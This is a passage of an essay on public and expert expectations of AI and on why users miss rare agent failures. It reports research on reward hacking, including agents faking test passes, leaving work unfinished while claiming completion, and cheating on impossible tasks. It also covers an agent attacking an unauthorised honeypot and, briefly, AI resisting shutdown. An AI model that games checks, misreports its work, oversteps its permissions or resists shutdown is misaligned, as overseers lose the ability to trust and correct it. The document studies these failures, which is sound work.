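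The groups also reasoned similarly about consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, but don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. When the researchers entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied growth in the American economy in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees. According to Park, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference.

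The exposure explanation is plausible here, since staff have watched AI change their own jobs and can work with models before the public gets them. But if seeing better AI were the whole explanation, one might expect staff to rate its present abilities much more highly than others do, and they don't. Perhaps staff differ because they have watched AI improve quickly, which could lead them to expect faster progress than people who rate its present abilities about the same.

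Selection could produce the same pattern. People who expect AI to transform science within a few years have more reason to join a company trying to build such AI than people who think progress will soon stall. Employees then work with colleagues who expect rapid progress, and many stand to gain financially if it happens. The large time savings they report don't settle the question, because METR's experiments showed that experienced programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

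Anthropic's *Economics* page lists a companion piece, *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*, whose title states the exposure explanation as fact. The staff survey cannot establish that explanation because it polled current employees only once and has no record of what they expected before they joined. A better test would survey recruits in their first week and again a year later. The case for exposure would be much stronger if expectations rose both among the people who stayed and among those who later left.

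### The experts disagree too

Other surveys of experts don't support the conclusion one might draw from Anthropic's staff, that experts expect faster progress than the public and therefore see greater danger. The surveys' results depend heavily on who counts as an expert and what the survey asks.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew, 2025) compares survey responses from 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom Pew found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On AI's effect on daily life, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Fewer jobs were expected by 64% of the public and 39% of the experts.

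On several broad questions, many experts are considerably more optimistic than the public. But the experts also differed by gender, with 63% of men and only 36% of women expecting AI's effect on the country to be positive. That gap is about two-thirds as large as the one between all the experts and the public. Pew did the polling in the second half of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, so the exact percentages may well have changed.

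Selection also affects these answers, because people who think a technology will do harm are less likely to spend a career developing it. Experts know more about AI than the public, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they may have been optimistic about it before they became experts.

A 2026 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a different picture of the pace of progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when panelists expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events).

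Those dates seem hard to reconcile with the views of one company's staff, over half of whom expect AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030. Some of the difference comes from the questions, since AI could do 80% of a software engineer's tasks and still fall short of the best professionals in law, medicine or management. But the two groups probably also expect different rates of progress, so a reader who wants to defer to experts would have to choose which group to trust.

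Severin Field studied the reasons for such disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, and P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of its probability. Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research, which objections they had to it and how they reacted to its arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent people may not be able to control.

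Despite this division, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. An agent could resist shutdown because it could not finish its task once it was off, even if it had no hostility toward anyone. The experts least concerned about AI tended to be the least familiar with ideas like this one.

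Unconcerned experts might worry more if they knew more, but the survey doesn't establish this. People who already worry about AI will read more about why it might be dangerous, just as people who like AI will use it more. The claim that experts are calm because they don't know the arguments is therefore as unproven as the claim that users are calm because they know AI. With only 111 respondents, the survey is also a better guide to the kinds of disagreement among experts than to how common each view is.

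Field's result does show that people can have technical expertise without knowing much about a particular risk. A researcher can be very good at training models, or a programmer can spend a thousand hours with a coding agent, without having thought much about what an agent might do to avoid being switched off.

People can also be both optimistic and concerned about AI. An expert could expect AI to cure diseases and make most people richer, and also see a 5% chance that it ends in catastrophe. This person would count as an optimist on Pew's question about overall effects, and probably as concerned on Field's question about catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* found that, among ordinary users too, the same person tended to have both hopes and fears.

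### Questions about ability and questions about danger

Someone who says they are "not worried about AI" might mean that it isn't very capable now, that it will never become capable enough to be dangerous, or that it will become extremely capable and do as people ask. These beliefs could be right or wrong for different reasons, and researchers can't distinguish them with a single question about worry.

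*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on an index that combines responses to six statements into one score. More than 7,300 American adults took part in October 2026, and the overall score was 42 out of 100, which is slightly negative. People expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Someone could hold both expectations whether they believed frontier agents were perfectly obedient or about to escape human control.

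*The AI expectations gap* separates present from future ability much better. Its questions suit a study of the economy, covering what AI can do, how widely people will adopt it, how much it will do without supervision, how much time it will save and how quickly people who lose their jobs will find new ones. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 has not said whether the AI that makes it would follow instructions. The 91% therefore measures a belief about capability and is not evidence that Anthropic's staff think AI is dangerous or that they think it is safe.

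The Economic Index Survey has the same limitation. The respondents most enthusiastic about delegating to AI expect it to do more, and they feel good about how this will affect their pay, job security and the meaning they find in work. They could reasonably hold that view and still fear what an agent might do with access to a power grid.

Two of the surveys described here include questions that deal fairly directly with AI acting against what people intend: Field's, which put the arguments about catastrophic risk to experts, and the Public Record, which has a single item about AI "going rogue". Pew's work also finds that fear of AI becoming uncontrollable contributes to public concern, although its headline comparison between experts and the public is about AI's broad effects. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 Americans published by the campaign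 group Future of Life Institute, at least has separate sections on current AI and the risks of advanced AI. This makes it harder to confuse opinions about the two.

The Public Record's results imply that between a quarter and half of Americans were at least somewhat worried about AI going rogue in late 2025. Every harm in the survey worried at least a quarter of respondents, but only job loss, cognitive dependency and misinformation worried more than half. Americans were more likely to worry about people misusing AI for crime, surveillance or terrorism than about AI going rogue.

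Even this item is ambiguous, since one person may read "going rogue" as a robot uprising and another as a coding agent deleting a database. The heaviest users were less worried about it, but the survey doesn't show whether they thought AI was too weak to go rogue, too well behaved, or too closely supervised. Each reason would have different implications for a frontier agent with more ability, a different model or fewer safeguards.

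Low worry among users is weak evidence that they see no need for oversight. The heaviest users were less likely than the public to want AI development slowed or stopped, and they trusted AI companies more. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public. People may support regulation for many reasons, such as privacy, so this doesn't show that users secretly fear rogue agents.

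The Public Record also hints at how judgements of ability can turn into trust. Respondents rated how well AI could do 14 workplace tasks and said how much AI involvement they would like in each. The better they thought AI was at a task, the more involvement they were willing to accept. That is sensible if the main danger is errors in a spreadsheet, but it would be a mistake if the danger came from an agent that could do the spreadsheet well and had access to the company's bank account. The survey did not ask respondents to consider an agent with that kind of access.

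A survey could test the inference from consumer agents to frontier agents by describing the same system to every respondent, such as an unreleased model that will work for a week with access to a company's servers. Respondents would then answer separately whether the agent would be able to get around its restrictions, whether it would try, and whether anyone would notice. Comparing heavy users' answers with non-users' would show where their beliefs differ, but not who was right, because even the heaviest user's answer about whether the agent would try would depend on how often they had seen an agent face that choice.

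## Why one person's use rarely shows rare failures

Someone who has used an agent for a thousand sessions has good evidence of what it usually does, but weak evidence about failures that happen once in several thousand sessions. Such failures still matter when millions of people use the same product.

Suppose an agent has the same small probability, p, of a serious failure in every session, and one session doesn't affect the next. The probability of n sessions without a serious failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, about 90% of people who have used the agent for 1,000 sessions have never seen a serious failure. If the agent handles ten million sessions a day across all users, it fails seriously about 1,000 times a day.

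Doctors face the same problem with rare side effects. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a vaccine that causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing at least one seizure, and 23,024 to have a 99% chance.

### What a clean record rules out

The same formula, run backwards, shows how high the failure rate could be for someone who has seen no failures. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

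(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

After n sessions without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about an operation with no complications, or who had not yet had a disaster themselves. They stated the rule for samples of more than 30.

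For a user with 1,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.3%, or about 1 in 333. A product with that failure rate and ten million sessions a day would fail 30,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean sessions, or more than eight years at ten a day. The vendor would replace the model many times in those years, and strictly speaking, the count restarts with each new model.

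The 0.3% figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should combine a clean record with whatever else they know, and that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when used in later decisions. A user may have good reasons to think the failure rate is far below 0.3%, such as the vendor's own tests, but those reasons come from outside the user's thousand sessions.

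### When clean sessions are not evidence

Failures cluster in particular situations. For example, agents misbehave more often on impossible tasks, which most people seldom set. Assuming that every session carries the same risk, as we have so far, therefore overstates a typical user's chance of seeing a failure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has one of two agents and at first thinks each is equally likely. One is safe on every task. The other behaves perfectly on ordinary tasks but misbehaves on 20% of impossible ones, perhaps by faking a result. After 1,000 sessions, the user has seen nothing wrong and wants to know which agent it is.

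If only 2 of the 1,000 sessions contained an impossible task, the safe agent would certainly produce a clean record, and the other agent would produce one with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other, is therefore 1 to 0.64. Starting from even odds, this gives odds of 1 to 0.64 that the agent is safe, which is a probability of 1/1.64, or about 61%. The other 998 sessions don't change this estimate, because both agents would have behaved identically in them.

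| Impossible tasks among the sessions | Chance that the unsafe agent leaves a clean record | New belief that the agent is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 61% |
| 5 | 33% | 75% |
| 14 | 4% | 96% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | Practically 100% |

The last row shows the result of mistakenly treating all 1,000 sessions as relevant. The user would be almost completely certain that the agent is safe, even though only two sessions really tested it. At 2 impossible tasks per 1,000 sessions, the user would need about 7,000 sessions to get the 14 tests required for 96% confidence.

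Even the 61% is right only if the user would have noticed any misbehaviour. If users catch only half of the faked results, the unsafe agent appears to behave well on 90% of impossible tasks, and the user's confidence that their agent is safe rises only to 55%.

The unsafe agent misbehaves in about 1 of every 2,500 of this user's sessions. A research team that gives the same agent impossible tasks half the time would see it misbehave in 1 of every 10. The user's experience, though accurate for their own work, would badly underestimate how often the agent misbehaves in the team's.

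### How people judge odds they have sampled

Few people calculate likelihood ratios about their software. The best-known experiment on how people judge rare events from experience is reported in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004). The researchers gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles worth small amounts of real money. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome per press, before choosing which to play for money.

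One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons. Across the six choices in the study, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and five of the six differences were statistically significant. The students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they really were, while those who pressed buttons chose as if rare events were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

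Small samples explain much of this. The students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in total before deciding, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than expected from its true probability. In the choice above, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

This would happen even if nobody made a mistake. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event. On average, each person should see the event twice, but 392 people see it once or never, 285 see it twice, and 323 see it more often. The split becomes more lopsided as the event gets rarer. If the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance, nearly everyone sees it less often than expected, and a handful of people see it far more often.

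Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that this statistical effect explained almost all of the original finding. They reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had actually seen, and most choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard account in which people give small probabilities too much weight. In their own replication with 46 students, people's estimates of the odds closely matched what they had sampled, with a median correlation of 0.97. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued instead that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting.

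*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), the largest review, supports parts of both positions. It combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, or about 20 when one option was safe and the other risky. Sampling error was the largest cause. When people decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. But a gap remained even when the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true ones, so Fox and Hadar's "almost entirely" looks too strong.

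The dispute affects what would help users judge the risk. If sampling error is the only problem, users reason well enough from what they have seen, and better data should correct them. If people also give rare events too little weight, even a user who has seen an agent fail may act as though it won't happen again. Giving more weight to recent experience could contribute to this. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

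These experiments differ greatly from agent use. They counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and Olschewski and colleagues (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, note that most such research uses a simplified task with two options and numbers as feedback. Severity may also matter. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also extreme, and Hertwig and Wulff describe how one very bad experience can make people avoid an option permanently. A programmer whose agent once deleted a week's work may well overestimate the danger. Most programmers have had no such experience, and sampling error is enough to explain why the danger feels remote to them.

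### What forums and news add

One objection is that users don't rely only on their own sessions. They also read forums, talk to colleagues and see news stories about agents that went wrong, and these sources draw on far more experience than any one user has.

The objection that users pool their experience is a good one, because even a small group is likely to encounter a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 sessions, a user with 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while among thirty such users there is a 95% chance that at least one will. Pooling also widens the range of tasks. In the invented example of the two agents, ten million sessions would include 20,000 impossible tasks and 4,000 cases of misbehaviour. If agents commonly did something flagrant on tasks that consumers set, the public would probably hear about it.

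Forums are much worse at showing how often something happens, because the number of reports depends not only on the failure rate but also on the number of sessions, the share of failures that users notice and the share of those that they post about. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of 10,000 sessions, and users notice a tenth of the failures and post about a twentieth of what they notice. Ten million sessions would then produce five reports. An agent with a failure rate 200 times lower, or one in two million sessions, would also produce five reports if users noticed and posted about every failure.

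Users are far more likely to post on forums about some kinds of failure than others. Someone whose database is deleted will almost certainly notice and have a story to tell. But if an agent quietly weakens a test, the user is satisfied and has nothing to post. Collecting reports from a million users doesn't reveal a failure that none of them can see. Forums can also make failures look more common than they are, since a single dramatic incident may circulate for weeks and look like several, and some reports blame the agent for the user's own mistake.

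People often give more weight to their own experience than to descriptions, according to Hertwig and Wulff, and a warning has less effect after a run of safe experiences than before it. They cite the nearly 800,000 people who live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most residents have never seen it erupt.

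This might help explain why heavy users of AI worry less than other people. Daily users see a long run of uneventful sessions and may give failures too little weight. People who know agents mainly from news stories read descriptions of failures and may give them too much. Both groups could be responding normally to the information they have. No survey has tested this explanation, and it may instead be that people who worry less are more likely to become heavy users.

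### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer can put the same request to a model thousands of times, which users and forums can't do, and find out whether the model misbehaves once in 50 tries or once in 50,000. A user who gets one harmless answer learns only that the model didn't misbehave that time.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare failures by estimating each query's "elicitation probability". This is the probability that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. It is tiny for most queries but much larger for a few, and these few account for much of the risk. As people send more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise.

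To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It would be 2.25 for 10,000 queries, giving a probability of about 1 in 180, and about 1.69 for 100,000 queries, giving roughly 1 in 50. A behaviour that looked negligible in the small test would be fairly easy to trigger with the worst query in the large deployment.

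Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They can also calculate the chance of at least one failure across all queries, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the clean-session formula with a different probability for each query. This chance can be high even when no single query has a high probability of failure.

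They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using small sets of queries to forecast the worst query in sets of up to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was larger, at about fiftyfold. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its extreme end.

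Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude would pick power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different standing instructions. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it has tools.

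The method's main assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed the number of queries but not the kind, and tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Their method could therefore help a developer predict what will happen over a million more ordinary sessions. It is much less useful for predicting what will happen when people give agents new kinds of task, and a user who extrapolates from coding sessions to a week-long run on a company's servers has the same problem.

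*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a hundredth of an occurrence. With only 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also showed that one answer reveals little about this risk. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully on a single try, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

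Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. People who phrase requests differently could therefore have different experiences of the same model. The experiments covered single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason step by step, so they don't give failure rates for agents.

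*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in even smaller models. Some existing methods often estimated these probabilities as exactly zero because their search never found an input that triggered the event. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. A user who has seen no failures may likewise not have tried an input that triggers one.

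Before releasing a model, OpenAI now tests it more directly by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

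Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, mainly because many of those rates barely changed.

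Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat gives independent researchers a known number of conversations to divide the failures by, which forums don't. But agents are harder to replay than chats because their results depend on files, websites and other tools that keep changing. When OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding agents, it had to use a second model to imitate those tools.

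Even with all these conversations, OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million, but it would happen about once a day in a service that handles ten million conversations a day.

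## How difficulty and length change what agents do

Consumer agents can probably do most of what people ask of them, and on those tasks the simplest way to get a good result is to do the work. Agents can behave differently when a task is too hard for them, takes very long, or produces a result that nobody can easily check, most likely because of how developers train them.

### What training rewards

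Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The grader may be a set of tests, another AI model or a person, but it can only score what it detects. If a faked result passes, training makes the model more likely to fake results. A model can learn reward hacking in this way and continue it in ordinary use, even though its work is no longer scored.

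Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability q, and the grader catches a fake with probability d. A pass scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. Honest work then scores q on average and faking scores 1 − d, so faking scores higher whenever 1 − d is greater than q. The numbers below are invented.

| Task | Honest attempt passes (q) | Grader catches a fake (d) | Average for honest work | Average for faking |
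| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple bug, good tests | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Very hard bug, equally good tests | 5% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Long research report, quick look | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The tests catch fake fixes equally well for both bugs, but on the hard one, faking has twice the expected reward of honest work. If the task is impossible, honest work gets no reward, so even a fake that passes once in a hundred tries does better on average.

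Developers can penalise cheating. If an agent loses 1 point when the grader catches a fake, and d is the chance of being caught, faking earns an average of (1 − d) − d, or 1 − 2d. That is −0.8 for both bugs, so honest work again earns more. For the research report it is 0.6, which is still more than honest work earns, because the grader misses most of the fakes. Developers could also give points for admitting failure, but the grader would then have to tell real obstacles from invented excuses, which can be just as hard as catching fakes.

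This example simplifies real training. A model doesn't do these sums, and nobody can predict exactly how a habit from one kind of task will carry over to another. But the example suggests why an agent might fix simple bugs honestly and still fake results when it gets stuck.

### What Greenblatt saw

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes in detail how an agent behaves on harder work. Published in April 2026, it draws mainly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models that anyone could use.

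On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where the omission wouldn't be obvious. In its reports, it often listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out what it hadn't done.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which one operation can proceed while another waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, the model said it hadn't.

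Greenblatt tried several remedies, including a checklist, a second agent as reviewer, and a program that kept the agent running until it output a promise that the work was complete. Sometimes the agent output the promise when the work was incomplete.

Opus 4.6 left less work unfinished, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its ability to take in more text at once. But Greenblatt also saw much more blatant cheating, well over half the time on some kinds of task. In one project, several agents worked separately on raising a score, and one of them raised it by cheating. Greenblatt then had another agent combine their approaches and describe the differences. That agent didn't flag the cheating in its description, though it acknowledged the cheating immediately when asked, and Greenblatt wasted time improving a result that depended on it. The comparison between the two models is rough, because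 Greenblatt had moved on to harder tasks around the time Opus 4.6 came out.

Greenblatt suggests that this behaviour, which the essay calls "apparent-success-seeking", comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training, mainly because of how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. Greenblatt doesn't think the models were carrying out a hidden plan. The explanation is a guess, as Greenblatt says, but a LessWrong commenter pointed out that it resembles Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, written years before these models existed. That earlier version makes the explanation more credible than if it had been made up to fit the observations.

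Greenblatt's use of AI was far from typical. The tasks were often very difficult, hard to check or unlike ordinary software work, and many ran in a scaffold where a planning agent assigned work to other agents for long periods without human involvement. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see these problems less often. A programmer who is satisfied with a model and Greenblatt, who saw these problems, could therefore both be describing the same model accurately.

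The scaffold can't explain everything, since Greenblatt also saw Opus 4.5 skip parts of a small research project in Claude Code with its default setup. Greenblatt had told the agent to reproduce a published experiment, test some variations, and be thorough. Still, these are one person's observations, without a count of how many tasks went well.

### Forecasts and later models

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as close to the limits of future models as Greenblatt's tasks were to those of Opus 4.6. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the answer.

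The condition about future limits matters because the tasks that are too hard for an agent change as it improves. Someone who gives each new model the same work will see fewer faked results, even if newer models behave the same way when stuck, because they get stuck less often. That person may conclude that agents have become more honest.

Later models seem to have improved in some ways that are easier to measure. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of the essay, and one commenter found it better at finishing the whole task. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a web agency's reading of Anthropic's tests, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. That comparison slightly overstates the progress, since Sonnet was not Anthropic's strongest model line.

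But the old complaints haven't gone away. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 886 real sessions from its own use of Mythos 5 and found that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model released in November 2026, still includes advice for when "a turn ends before the work is done". Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites Anthropic's finding that the closely related Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. That rate depends on which tests Anthropic chose, so it can't be applied to research in general, and quitting is much less worrying if the model says it has quit.

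### Misalignment or lack of ability

A reader of Redwood Research's blog, who had seen similar problems with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, asked how anyone could tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge its work accurately. The difference affects what a user should expect from the next model. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes and notice more of them if the problem is poor judgment, but it may get better at hiding them if training has taught it to do that.

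Greenblatt accepts that many of the examples mix misalignment with lack of ability. The best evidence for misalignment is how quickly the agents admitted they hadn't finished. An agent that says "no" as soon as someone asks whether it finished can evidently tell that it didn't, so its first report wasn't wrong for lack of ability. But the question also hints that something is wrong. Greenblatt noticed that when asked to look for issues, an agent sometimes assumed there must be one, and once kept asking where it was. A fairer test would ask the same question after the work was complete and count how often the agent reported gaps that didn't exist.

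Another commenter argued that lack of ability could be the more serious problem. People can see an agent cutting corners even on fairly easy tasks, so developers know about the problem and have a reason to fix it. An agent that tries hard and produces a subtly wrong answer is harder to catch, because the answer looks right to people and to the agent itself.

The most substantial disagreement came from an employee of an AI company who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned". This person accepted Greenblatt's observations and now thought the behaviour was more common than before, but said that the models lacked several worse traits that had once seemed plausible at this level of ability, such as seeking power across many situations or strategically undermining their own training. The behaviour Greenblatt describes consists of learned habits, which are easier to detect than a strategy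 and less likely to do harm beyond making the agent less useful.

Greenblatt agreed with most of this but was less reassured, partly because scheming, in which a model strategically deceives its developers to pursue its own goals, seemed unlikely to begin with. Looking back, Greenblatt would have given only about a 2% chance that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would be scheming, and someone who didn't expect scheming learns little from its absence. A third commenter raised an objection that applies even more directly to long runs, arguing that these models' lack of long-term goals isn't surprising because developers have mostly trained them on fairly short, self-contained tasks, and that models trained on longer work might develop such goals.

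Some other users told Greenblatt that overselling was less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but that Codex was also less competent on loosely specified tasks. One programmer reported that Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, broke a test several times a week and then said the test had already been failing, almost always without having checked. The same programmer had never seen it complete a change that affected more than about 100 places in a program. Another user found that the trouble began when the agent seemed to treat a task as hopeless, and that it helped to describe failing tests as useful information and small steps as progress.

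These reports come from people who chose to comment on an essay about misbehaving AI, so they can't show how common the problems are. They suggest that the size of a task strongly affects how agents behave, even in everyday programming.

### Tests with impossible tasks

When researchers deliberately make a task impossible, a false report of success can't be blamed on bad luck or on a grader that misjudged good work. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes coding tasks so that an agent can pass only by cheating. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent would fail the test and point out the conflict. The leading models of 2025 frequently cheated instead, and stronger models generally cheated more.

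Apollo Research ran a similar test on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published the result in the model's system card, its report on the model's tests and risks. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, which are older and less capable models. GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive behaviour in Apollo's other tests of this kind.

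Anthropic's figures moved the other way. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the share of impossible tasks on which each model cheated, with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Impossible task | Instruction against cheating | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
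| Using a computer's screen | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview was more capable and cheated less, so the pattern in *ImpossibleBench* that more capable models cheat more doesn't always hold. But Mythos Preview still cheated on one in five impossible coding tasks when told not to. A similar instruction may have made Opus 4.6 behave worse when it operated a computer through its screen. Adding "don't cheat" to a prompt is therefore only a limited safeguard for users.

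OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder version of this test, prompted by the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which difficult or impossible security problems played a central part. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a secret piece of text called a flag. It then hid a second copy of the flag in the infrastructure around the exercise. This was a honeypot, a tempting target the agent had no permission to attack. Breaking into it took real effort but was much easier than solving the assigned problem.

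GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time with its reasoning at the maximum setting and the usual safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem honestly only 1.3% of the time. This is strong evidence that developers can change how a model behaves near the limit of its ability and can overcome the incentive to cheat in training.

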